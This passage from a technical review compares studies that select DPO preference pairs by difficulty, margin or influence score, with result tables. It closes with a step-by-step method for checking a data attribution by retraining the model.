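They also varied the share of SHP pairs they kept. Accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5%, 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%, then stayed between 69.8% and 70.8% up to the full dataset. They recommend keeping 10–15%, but the curve is nearly flat above 10%. The 5% selection contains about 19,000 pairs, more than twice the 7,700 Skywork pairs that gave good results, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain its low accuracy. The pairs with the lowest margins may be poor training data.

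Qi and colleagues tested a baseline they call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. With 10% of the data, it did worse than random selection in six of eight DPO comparisons. This is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' recommendation, and not a direct comparison of easy and hard pairs, because Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the validation-loss method. Gao and colleagues also keep half the data and warn that keeping much less leaves only the simplest pairs.

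### Does the gradient argument hold?

Qi and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that undecided pairs have the largest gradient weight. But pairs with negative margins have even larger weights, and their signed ranking selects those first. If 8% of a dataset had negative margins, those pairs would fill four-fifths of the selection, leaving one-fifth for undecided pairs. Qi and colleagues don't report what share of their selected pairs had negative margins.

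The argument also uses one model's margins to explain another model's gradients. Every pair starts DPO with the same weight, so a low margin from the selecting model predicts a larger weight later only if the same pairs are difficult for the model being trained. A large gradient means only that a pair will change the model a lot, possibly for the worse.

Deng and colleagues came close to testing what happens with the pairs that a signed ranking takes first. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on different selections of 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They computed implicit margins from the same 3B model before and after a short DPO run, and explicit margins from a Skywork reward model. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4.

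| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Implicit margins nearest zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most positive implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Explicit margins nearest zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most positive explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
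| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

In all three datasets, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins produced far worse models than training on randomly selected pairs. Undecided pairs, the ones to choose according to the gradient argument, also did somewhat worse than random pairs. The argument therefore fails as a general explanation. Qi and colleagues' measured gains over random selection still stand, but they used a different model to select pairs and kept different shares of them.

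Keeping easy pairs was not reliable either. Selecting pairs with the most positive implicit margins did worse than random selection on TL;DR, and selecting those with the most positive explicit margins did slightly worse than random on HH-RLHF. Only selecting by both margins combined did well on all three datasets.

### Combining two margins

Deng and colleagues support their preference for large margins with an argument about noise. Suppose the better response truly leads by 2, but the labeler's error adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance. The labeler then acts on a lead of 4 half the time and 0 the other half. The average probability of the correct label is

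$$\frac{\sigma(4)+\sigma(0)}{2}\approx\frac{0.98+0.50}{2}=0.74$$

A probability of 0.74 corresponds to a margin of about 1.05, so the noise has shrunk the fitted margin by almost half, an effect Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which the labeler saw a lead of 4, the fitted margin rises to 4. Selecting pairs with large margins therefore counteracts the shrinkage but can overshoot, and the researchers say that training then needs regularization or early stopping.

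This explains why noisy data makes a model less decisive, but it explains less clearly why selection improves the model. In the example, the right response ranks higher both before and after selection. The benefit is clearer when errors are large enough to reverse labels, because pairs with large observed margins are less likely to be mislabeled.

In their main experiment, they selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, by the combined probability that the label is right. They used two versions of Llama-3-8B, one after SFT on open data and one already tuned by Meta. They also used two versions of UltraFeedback, one with its original answers and one with answers sampled from a Llama model.

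| Dataset and model | Combined score, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, SFT model | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Meta's tuned model | 30.0 | 22.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama's own answers, SFT model | 21.7 | 11.6 | 19.9 |
| Llama's own answers, Meta's tuned model | 36.4 | 31.5 | 32.3 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The advantage over a random tenth is between 5 and 10 points, much larger than in Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments. The advantage over the full dataset is between 1 and 4 points.

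A single margin often did almost as well as the combination. The implicit margin alone reached 19.3% and 29.7% on the original UltraFeedback, and the explicit margin alone reached 21.1% and 35.1% on Llama's own answers. Combining them is useful mainly because a developer doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

Compared with training on the full dataset, the selected tenth of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 6.5 points for a Qwen model of the same size, and only 0.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 made small selections more effective, so that 3,000 pairs roughly matched the full dataset. With a smaller $\beta$, a pair's margin grows more slowly and the pair keeps its gradient weight for longer.

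Selecting pairs also helped when the model generated new training data as it improved. In each of three rounds, Deng and colleagues sampled answers to 20,000 prompts and kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs. Meta's tuned model finished with a length-controlled win rate of 48.5% when trained on the selected pairs and 44.5% when trained on all of them. The SFT model finished at 32.3% with selection and 29.0% without, although selection had given it a slightly lower win rate after the first round.

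Huang and colleagues combined the margins differently. They ranked pairs by alignment potential, which is higher when the explicit margin is large and the absolute implicit margin is small. They kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, from each of two datasets built from UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3-8B wrote the answers in one dataset and Gemma-2-9B wrote those in the other, and ArmoRM labeled both. The researchers then trained each model on the selected pairs of its own answers using SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

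All three ways of selecting pairs (by explicit margin, by small implicit margin and by alignment potential) beat a random 40% of the pairs, and alignment potential did best. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate for the two models, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also did best when a different reward model labeled Llama's answers, and when Gemma was trained with DPO instead of SimPO.

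These results partly support keeping hard pairs. Alignment potential favors pairs whose two responses the model barely separates, but only if the reward model scores one response clearly higher. It therefore avoids many of the near-ties that selecting for a small implicit margin alone would include. The experiment's only baseline was random selection, so it doesn't show whether discarding 60% of the pairs was better than keeping them.

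Huang and colleagues also tested the score on data the models generated themselves. They started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added 10,000 pairs built from rewritten prompts. For Llama trained with SimPO, choosing the added pairs by alignment potential gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.8%, compared with 41.1% when choosing them by explicit margin. For Gemma, the win rates were 66.9% and 66.8%. The implicit margin evidently added useful information for Llama but almost none for Gemma.

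### Middling gaps

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that a moderate gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair works best. They gathered responses from 17 open models, including the 8B Tulu 3 model they wanted to train, and a large language model scored each response from 0 to 9. They trained on 30,000 pairs at a time with ordinary DPO and averaged the results of six benchmarks covering chat, math, coding, reasoning and instruction following.

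Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points worked best. He et al. reason that smaller gaps are often noise and larger ones make the comparison trivial. They also recommend absolute scores of at least 8, which only the chosen response can reach because the scale ends at 9 and the gap is at least 2. The rejected response then scores between 5 and 7, so the model learns to prefer a very good answer to a decent one rather than to a terrible one.

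Because of how they chose prompts, a pair can be middling within the whole dataset and still be one of the clearest comparisons for its prompt. They scored five responses to each prompt and found that prompts with a low variance in scores gave better models, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. The cutoff was a variance of 1.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a gap of 2 or 3 is among the widest available for such a prompt.

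The complete recipe used only 14,000 pairs and raised the average score by 5.3 points over a baseline with ordinary preference data. Changes to the response pairs contributed 2.5 of those points. These changes combined the score gap with higher absolute scores and a mixture of the model's own answers and those of other models, so the gap contributed at most 2.5 points in that recipe, unless the other changes lowered the score.

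Scoring the pairs with Llama-3.1-70B gave better models than scoring them with a specialized reward model, by 1.4 points on average, even though the reward model was more accurate on RewardBench (94.3% against 84.0%). The reward model with the best benchmark result may therefore not be the best one for selecting pairs by reward gap.

### Training on hard pairs in another way

Deleting a hard pair also deletes two written answers, at least one of which may be good. Pang and colleagues tried to keep the good answers. They measured difficulty by the gap between the two answers' quality ratings, which UltraFeedback already includes. They first split the data into easy, medium and hard groups, took 5,000 random pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Raw and length-controlled win rates fell as the pairs got harder. The three samples were the same size, so the amount of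 data can't explain the difference.

They attribute the decline to what happens when two responses are much alike. Lowering the probability of the rejected response then also lowers the probability of the chosen one, as it did for the pairs of refusals in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their method, MixDPO, avoids this by switching to SFT on the chosen response whenever the rating gap is below a threshold $\tau$. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

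$$\ell_{\text{Mix}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(m) & \text{if } s_w-s_l\ge\tau\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) & \text{if } s_w-s_l<\tau\end{cases}$$

Training starts with DPO on the easy pairs, widest gaps first, and ends with SFT on the hard pairs. About 12% of UltraFeedback pairs (7,387) count as hard at a threshold of 0.5.

For Llama-3-8B, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, and the raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled rate rose from 5.1% to 7.7%. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, although Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across three benchmarks.

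To find out what the hard pairs contributed, they compared three endings to the same DPO stage: more DPO on the hard pairs, no further training, and SFT on the hard pairs. SFT gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than no further training, without much loss in the raw rate. The final SFT stage was therefore useful, but the result doesn't show that the gain depended on using hard pairs. SFT trains only on the chosen responses and makes no use of the comparison with the rejected ones. A short round of it after DPO might help whichever responses it uses, for example by making the model less wordy. Repeating the final stage with chosen responses from easy pairs would test whether the hard pairs mattered.

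The threshold also has to be low. At 1.0, the length-controlled win rate was 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. A threshold of 1.5 sends about half of the dataset to SFT. The length-controlled win rate was then 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training, and the raw win rate fell to 2.6%. Ignoring the comparison does little harm when the pair is a near-tie, but it evidently does more harm with other pairs.

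### The experiments side by side

The gains in the table are in percentage points, and LC stands for the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study | Pairs kept | Main training data | Gain over a random subset of the same size | Result compared with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Easiest 50% by validation loss | UltraFeedback | Not tested | LC +6.7 and +12.0; math scores fell |
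| Wibisono and colleagues | Easiest 20% by an oracle's reward gap | Not specified in the abstract | Easy pairs beat hard ones | Often equal or better |
| Qi and colleagues | Hardest 10% by signed implicit margin | Four datasets | LC +0.9 to +1.3 | LC 0.0 to +2.4; reward models usually worse |
| Deng and colleagues | Top 10% by combined margins | Two versions of UltraFeedback | LC +4.9 to +10.1 | LC +1.4 to +4.1 |
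| Huang and colleagues | Top 40% by alignment potential | Answers to UltraFeedback prompts | LC +2.5 and +6.2 | Not tested in this experiment |
| He and colleagues | Score gaps of 2 or 3 out of 9 | ShareGPT and UltraFeedback prompts | Up to +2.5 on six benchmarks, together with other changes | Not tested |
| Pang and colleagues | All, with SFT on the hardest 12% | UltraFeedback | Does not apply | LC +2.5 and +5.1; Arena-Hard fell for Llama |

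## How well difficulty scores predict a pair's effect

Pruning experiments test a whole selection of pairs at once, so they can't show whether a difficulty score predicts the effect of any one pair. Zhang and colleagues came closer by estimating the influence of every pair in a small dataset, then checking how well scores that take less compute reproduced those estimates.

### Influence by thirds

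The researchers sampled 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 target pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with SFT and then five epochs of DPO on the 5,000 pairs. After each epoch, they scored every training pair against the target set, split the pairs into thirds by score, and continued DPO from that checkpoint on each third separately.

| Third used for further training | Loss on the test pairs | Average margin on the test pairs |
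|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle influence | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest influence | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

Both models showed this pattern, and it persisted when the researchers used overlapping groups of 60% instead of thirds. They concluded that the middle of the ranking is the most valuable. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper percentile.

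After training on the lowest third, the test margin is below zero, meaning the model favors the rejected responses more than its reference model does. Many of these pairs must therefore train the model against the preferences in the test pairs. Reversed labels would have this effect, as would correct labels that follow a different standard. Zhang and colleagues describe the lowest third as largely uninformative, and probably noisy or ambiguous, but uninformative pairs would leave the margin roughly where it was.

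The poor result for the highest third is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the target set, which they show add noise to each pair's score, especially for pairs with large gradients. This makes the two ends of the ranking less reliable. But random noise weakens a ranking without reversing it, so it doesn't explain why the top third did worse than the middle. The cause may instead be that the score describes one small training step, while the experiment took many. The highest-scoring pairs may also resemble one another, as Heo and colleagues found with instruction data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

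The middle third is also mixed, since its pairs can have a modest benefit or almost no effect. A pair the model has already learned has a gradient weight near zero, so its influence is near zero too, and Zhang and colleagues note that such pairs end up in the middle.

### Predicting influence without gradients

The first of the two cheaper scores is the implicit margin, where a low value means a hard pair. The second is the loss difference:

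$$\text{LossDiff}(d)=\ell(d;\theta)-\ell(d;\theta_T)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model and $\theta_T$ is an auxiliary model trained on the target set. A positive value means that learning the target set makes the pair easier. If $\theta_T$ is a single gradient step of size $\eta$ away from $\theta$, then $\theta_T=\theta-\eta\,g_T$, and a first-order approximation gives

$$\text{LossDiff}(d)\approx\eta\,g_T^{\top}g_d$$

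This is $\eta$ times the influence score with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. The loss difference therefore estimates the same quantity as the influence score, so a high correlation between them is unsurprising. The loss difference isn't a difficulty score in the usual sense, because it needs a target set.

The loss difference had its strongest correlation with influence in the Qwen model (Pearson 0.77, Spearman 0.80), and the implicit margin had its strongest in the Llama model (Pearson 0.67, Spearman 0.66). Based on the squared Pearson correlations, the loss difference accounts for at most about 59% of the variation in influence, and the implicit margin for at most about 45%.

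The correlation with the margin is positive, so hard pairs tended to have low or negative influence even though they have the largest gradient weights. This makes sense if the model has learned the dataset's general preferences. A pair that the model ranks against its label then probably conflicts with the target pairs, which come from the same dataset, and its large weight makes the conflict worse.

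The margin became less informative with training. After five epochs, its Pearson correlation with influence on the Llama model was only 0.06, probably because the model had memorized the pairs it was scoring. It had trained on them, and after five passes it could have wide margins even on mislabeled ones. Someone who scores pairs by margin should use an early checkpoint or, better, a model that hasn't trained on them.

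Zhang and colleagues also compared the pairs each method selected. The overlap coefficient is the number of pairs in both selections divided by the size of the smaller selection.

| Overlap with truncated influence | Qwen, epochs 1 / 2 / 5 | Llama, epochs 1 / 2 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss difference | 0.70 / 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Implicit margin | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.55 |
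| Middle range of both | 0.78 / 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.70 / 0.67 |

Combining the scores clearly helps, but the overlap figures are hard to judge because the researchers don't report how many pairs each selection contained. Two random selections would have an expected overlap of 0.60 if each kept 60% of the data, but only 0.33 if each kept a third. In the last measurement for the margin on Llama, the overlap was still 0.55 even though the margin's correlation with influence had almost vanished, so a large part of the overlap may be chance.

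The two faster scores use much less compute than influence. On the Llama model, scoring the 5,000 pairs took about 5 minutes with them and 10 hours with influence. On the Qwen model, it took 2 minutes compared with 3 hours and 17 minutes. These times exclude training the auxiliary model.

### What the influence scores measured

Zhang and colleagues call their influence scores exact, but they replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix. The scores therefore describe the effect of the next small training step, not the effect of deleting the pair and retraining the model to convergence.

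Influence rankings can differ greatly depending on how an example's effect is defined. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares exact rankings under several definitions. Rankings for five training steps stayed close to those for one step. But the one-step effect was nearly uncorrelated with the effect given by the inverse Hessian, which describes changing an example's weight infinitesimally and then fully re-optimizing the model. Removing an example also gave a different ranking from changing its weight by a finite amount.

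A difficulty score could therefore have a correlation of 0.67 with one-step influence and almost none with the effect of deleting a pair. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain without individual pairs, so their correlations don't show how well the scores predict the effect of deletion. Their selection experiments provide better evidence, but only about groups of pairs.

### Does selecting by these scores help?

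The main experiments used five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and two training methods, DPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1. The researchers set aside 12,227 UltraFeedback pairs as the target set and selected from the other 48,908. They kept pairs in the middle range of both scores, which made up 50% to 64% of the data.

The selection improved the average win rate by 13.58% relative to training on everything, or about 9 percentage points when calculated from the individual results. Each model was compared with its own SFT version, not a strong outside model. The researchers call the win rate length-controlled, but they calculate it by counting wins and half of the ties, so the control appears to be just an instruction to the judge to ignore length.

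The table shows win rates after DPO, averaged over the UltraFeedback test prompts, AlpacaEval and Vicuna.

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Middle margins only | Middle loss differences only | Middle of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.4 | 66.8 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
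| Pythia-410M | 72.7 | 74.4 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 85.6 |

The margin column matters most here because the margin is the only true difficulty score in the table. Selecting by margin alone did almost nothing for the two 8B models but helped the three Pythia models by 5 to 11 points. Model size may explain the difference, but the 8B models also trained with LoRA while the Pythia models updated all their parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

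Selecting by loss difference worked better than selecting by margin for every model except the smallest. Both methods kept 80% of the pairs for the four larger models, so the advantage probably comes from the information in the target set. The combined selection kept fewer pairs, but random subsets of the same size did much worse, so using less data doesn't explain its gains.

The researchers also trained Pythia-410M on pairs selected by truncated influence itself. Its average win rate was 85.3%, almost the same as with the scores that take less compute. This supports the approximation, though only for one small model.

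Even the low-value pairs that were dropped evidently improved the models, though less than the other pairs did. Llama and Qwen models trained only on the dropped pairs beat their SFT versions in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Selecting pairs still helped when many of the target labels were flipped at random. With 40% flipped, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% from training on all pairs. Random flips mostly shrink the average target gradient rather than change its direction. Systematic errors, such as labels that always favor flattery, could change its direction, but this experiment didn't test them.

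Although scoring is fast, the whole procedure takes more compute than ordinary training. It trains for one epoch on all the training pairs and one on the target set, then retrains for two epochs on the selected pairs. When it selects 64% of the pairs, this adds up to about 2.5 epochs' worth of training, plus scoring, compared with 2 for an ordinary run.

### Why the pruning results conflict

Gao and colleagues recommend using the easiest half of the pairs, while Qi and colleagues recommend the hardest tenth. Response length and chance explain some of this conflict. The hardest tenth beat a random tenth by only about one point in length-controlled win rate. When Pang and colleagues repeated the easy-pair selection, the length-controlled win rate was slightly lower than with all pairs. For language models, both effects could be close to zero. It is still unclear why some selections of hard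 pairs do badly and others do slightly better than random.

**Budget**, the share of pairs selected, is the best-supported explanation, because the studies agree more about the very hardest pairs than their recommendations suggest. On SHP, Qi and colleagues got a worse reward model from the hardest 5% of pairs than from a random 10%, but a better one from the hardest 10%. Deng and colleagues got very poor models when they selected the pairs with the most negative margins, about 3% of UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues found apparent labeling errors among their very hardest pairs. All of these results would fit if a small group of the hardest pairs is harmful and the pairs just below them are useful. But the SHP evidence covers only one dataset and has no random 5% for comparison, and this explanation doesn't settle whether the rest of the harder half is worth keeping.

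The number of pairs selected also affects how to interpret a result that beats the full dataset. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on their 12,227 target pairs, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0%, compared with 62.5% when it was trained on four times as many pairs from the training set. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73.2%, compared with 76.6%. If a random fifth of the data does nearly as well as the rest, a small selection can match the full dataset without being especially well chosen.

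Ranking pairs by signed margin selects different pairs than ranking by absolute margin. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, pairs with the most negative margins did far worse than pairs with margins near zero. This makes the result from Qi and colleagues more puzzling, because their ranking selects negative margins first. One conjecture is that their scoring model disagreed with so few labels that most of the selected pairs were borderline.

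**The choice of scoring model** could also contribute. Qi and colleagues scored pairs with one model and trained another, but they got similar results with three different scoring models. Gao and colleagues' 7B model did almost as well with a 3B model's ranking as with its own. Changing the scoring model seems to affect how much a selection helps, but nobody has shown that it turns a harmful selection into a helpful one.

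Wrong labels alone can't explain the disagreement, because both studies used UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues tried label smoothing, which treats each label as 60% likely to be right. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.1 points for Mistral and lowered it by 0.5 points for Llama. Wibisono and colleagues assumed an oracle reward model to remove confounding factors, and easier pairs still worked better. Wrong labels probably cause some of the damage at the extreme end of the ranking.

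**Model capacity** may help explain why the right cutoff varies. Gao and colleagues found that larger models benefited from a larger share of the data, and Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs was largest in small models. The Pythia results fit this pattern, although selecting pairs with middle margins removes easy pairs as well as hard ones. But capacity doesn't explain why the findings conflict, since studies on both sides trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

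**The measure of success** explains part of the difference in results within one study. Qi and colleagues' selection usually gave lower reward-model accuracy than the full dataset but a higher win rate after DPO. The measure doesn't explain the difference between studies, because Lin and colleagues got better reward models from pairs with large gaps between the responses, and Wibisono and colleagues found easy pairs better for both reward models and DPO.

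The training method may matter as much as the selection. Gao and colleagues found that training on all pairs with SimPO instead of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.4 points for Mistral and 3.8 for Llama. These gains are more than half as large as those from keeping only the easiest half of the pairs. Some of the harm from hard pairs may come from how DPO uses them, as Pang and colleagues also think.

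It's also unclear how much of Qi and colleagues' result comes from difficulty. One of their baselines, ZIP, selects text that compresses poorly, which favors variety and ignores the labels and the model. Reward models trained on its selections scored within a point of the difficulty-based ones on three of the four datasets, and higher on one of those three (76.1% versus 75.2%). On the fourth, Skywork, difficulty-based selection did better (75.9% versus 72.8%). So on most of the datasets, varied text may explain much of the advantage over random selection.

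A more decisive experiment would use the model being trained to score the difficulty of each pair in one dataset, then compare easy, medium, hard and random selections of the same size. It would repeat the comparison at several sizes, with the same training method and a length-controlled judge. None of these studies did all of that.

### A shared order and a different value

Gao and colleagues found that different models learn pairs in nearly the same order, which they took as evidence that difficulty is a property of the pair. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a pair's quality depends on the model, and that a pair that helps one model may harm another. These findings are compatible because difficulty and quality are different quantities, so a pair can be equally hard for two models to learn but help only one of them.

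The difficulty cutoff can differ between models even if they rank the pairs in the same order. Gao and colleagues' estimates for different model sizes suggest that a pair both models rank at the 75th percentile of difficulty would be past the peak for the 3B model but still useful to the 14B model.

The correlations leave plenty of room for differences too. Suppose two models rank every pair's difficulty identically, and in each model the implicit margin has a correlation of 0.67 with influence. The lowest possible correlation between the two models' influence scores is

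$$0.67^2-\big(1-0.67^2\big)\approx-0.10$$

and the highest is 1. If whatever the margin leaves unexplained is unrelated between the models, the correlation is about 0.45. Knowing that two models agree about difficulty therefore says little about whether the same pairs will help both.

There is moderate direct evidence that a pair's value depends on the model. Selections overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. Selecting by alignment potential, the score that Huang and colleagues proposed, gave Qwen3-8B almost the same average win rate as the combined selection (68.6% compared with 68.7%), but gave Llama-3.1-8B a much lower one (78.5% compared with 86.0%). Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps in GPT-4's ratings raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 81.1% and left Qwen's unchanged at about 64%.

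These results show that the benefit of a selection varies between models. The stronger claim, that the same pair can help one model and harm another, rests mainly on influence estimates. A direct test would train each model on the pairs selected for the other. Gao and colleagues came closest to this when they successfully used a 3B model's ranking for a 7B model. Another model's ranking is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a developer should choose the cutoff again for each model.

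### Selecting pairs before they have labels

A difficulty score might be more useful for deciding which pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. The paper compared random selection with active preference learning. Active preference learning first picks the prompts where the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the model is least certain what to write, and then takes the pairs from those prompts with the largest absolute implicit margins. Although the method is called uncertainty-based, its second step favors pairs where the model's implicit preference is already strong.

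The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using 10,000 examples per setting and three random seeds. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. The researchers measured the win rate against the SFT model. They also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check that the model hadn't lost general ability.

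| Prompts, model and judge | Random: win rate / accuracy change | Active: win rate / accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 / +0.5 | 66.4 / +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 / −9.6 | 75.9 / +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5 / −1.6 | 72.0 / −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7 / +0.1 | 49.0 / +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7 / +1.1 | 43.9 / −9.4 |

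Random selection had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, model and judge. Each round of selection and training took about 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

Oh and colleagues see avoiding collapse as one possible benefit of active selection. In the harmlessness experiments, some runs with random selection collapsed, which explains the large drop for Gemma-2B, but runs with active selection did not. However, the last row of the table shows the reverse, and on UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, both methods lost an average of 9 to 10 points of accuracy for Qwen and Gemma. Any protection against collapse therefore seems to depend on the setting.

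The collapses also show that a high win rate from an unreliable judge doesn't mean a selection method worked. In one run, the average length of Gemma-2B's responses fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to the Beaver reward model rose above 70%.

The study tested only one way of choosing pairs, so it doesn't rule out others, such as selecting for variety. The result also doesn't conflict with Deng and colleagues, who improved models by selecting from pairs they had already labeled. Before a pair is labeled, a score can only measure how strongly the model prefers one response over the other. The judge's choice then determines whether training will reinforce or reverse that preference.

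### Size without direction

The influence formula shows what a difficulty score leaves out. Let $\bar b_T$ be the average of the target pairs' gradient differences, each multiplied by its own weight. The influence of a pair $d$ on the target set $T$ is then

$$I_T(d)=\beta^2\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(m_d)\big)}_{\text{difficulty}}\;\underbrace{\bar b_T^{\top}H^{-1}b_d}_{\text{direction}}$$

An implicit margin determines the first factor but not the second. Suppose the model ranks the responses in two pairs against their labels, each with a margin of −1, so both pairs have a gradient weight of 0.73. The chosen response is franker in the novelist pair and refuses a dangerous request in the other. The novelist pair should mostly affect how frank the model is, and the other how often it refuses. If the target set rewards flattery instead of frankness, the novelist pair's influence changes sign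 while its difficulty stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.67 between margin and influence using a target set from the same dataset as the training pairs. The target set therefore represented the general preferences that the model was already learning. In that case, the sign of the margin gives some direction because it shows whether a pair agrees with those preferences, but it doesn't show whether the pair concerns frankness, refusals or formatting.

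Experiments with narrower targets support this. When Min and colleagues searched for planted length and sycophancy biases, the reward model's confidence in each label, a difficulty score, did much worse than influence scores with suitable target sets. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on Skywork, a reward model trained on one selection of hard pairs did better on difficult chat questions than one trained on the full dataset, but much worse on reasoning, and a single difficulty ranking can't predict both changes.

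*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* found that exact influence rankings differed significantly depending on whether the measured behavior was the loss on a test example, the model's raw score for it or a hard margin. No score that ignores the measured behavior can therefore match all of these rankings.

Difficulty scores are still useful for finding pairs that will strongly affect the model, particularly when a developer doesn't yet know what is wrong with a dataset. To explain a specific behavior, the developer needs a score computed for that behavior, such as influence or a probe score. The loss difference might serve the same purpose with less compute if its auxiliary model were trained on examples of that behavior instead of general preferences. Zhang and colleagues used only general target sets, so this remains untested.

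## Checking an attribution by retraining

Every score for a preference pair, whether it comes from gradients, activations or difficulty, is a prediction of how training on that pair affects the model's behavior. The direct way to check it is to change the data, retrain and measure the behavior. Chance differences between training runs would hide the effect of one pair, so the test has to change hundreds or thousands of highly ranked pairs at once.

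### The test step by step

Suppose DPO has made a model more flattering toward novelists, and a developer has a score that ranks the preference pairs by how much they contributed. A sound test would go like this:

1. Choose the prompts, the judge and the measure of flattery before ranking anything. Keep these prompts separate from the target set used for scoring.
2. Measure flattery in both the SFT model and the DPO model. If the SFT model flatters just as much, the preference pairs are probably not the cause.
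3. Rank the pairs, with those expected to increase flattery the most at the top.
4. Remove several amounts, such as the top 1%, 3% and 10%.
5. Retrain from the same SFT checkpoint for each amount, with at least three random seeds. The seed determines chance elements of training such as the order of the batches.
6. Train a matching set of models with the same number of pairs removed at random, drawing new random pairs for each seed.
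7. Swap the labels of the top pairs and retrain, or add the pairs to a dataset that lacks them.
8. Check general ability and a few related behaviors in every model.

With three amounts and three seeds, steps 5 and 6 take 18 training runs.

Retraining without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs shows how much of the change comes from shorter training rather than from the ranking. If the top-ranked pairs are unusually long, removing random pairs of similar length instead shows whether length explains the result. Repeating the test with different numbers of pairs removed guards against a result that holds only at one cutoff. In the OLMo 2 experiment, for instance, which ranking did best depended on how many pairs the researchers removed.

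Adding pairs can reveal an effect that removing them misses. If SFT examples or near-copies of the top pairs also teach flattery, removing the top pairs may change nothing, even though they would teach flattery to a model that had not yet learned it.

The last step matters because a model may flatter less simply by doing everything worse. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a gain on the target should not excuse an unacceptable loss elsewhere. They describe an attempt to make a small model less toxic by filtering its pretraining documents. Dropping the 10% with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and 13% worse on a word-prediction test. Penalizing a small share of tokens during training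 instead cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The influence scores had therefore picked up a real effect, but removing whole documents was too coarse a way to use them.

Matlin and colleagues also warn that a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated it. If removing the top-ranked pairs makes the model flatter users less, the cause could be the pairs' tone or format rather than the praise in them.

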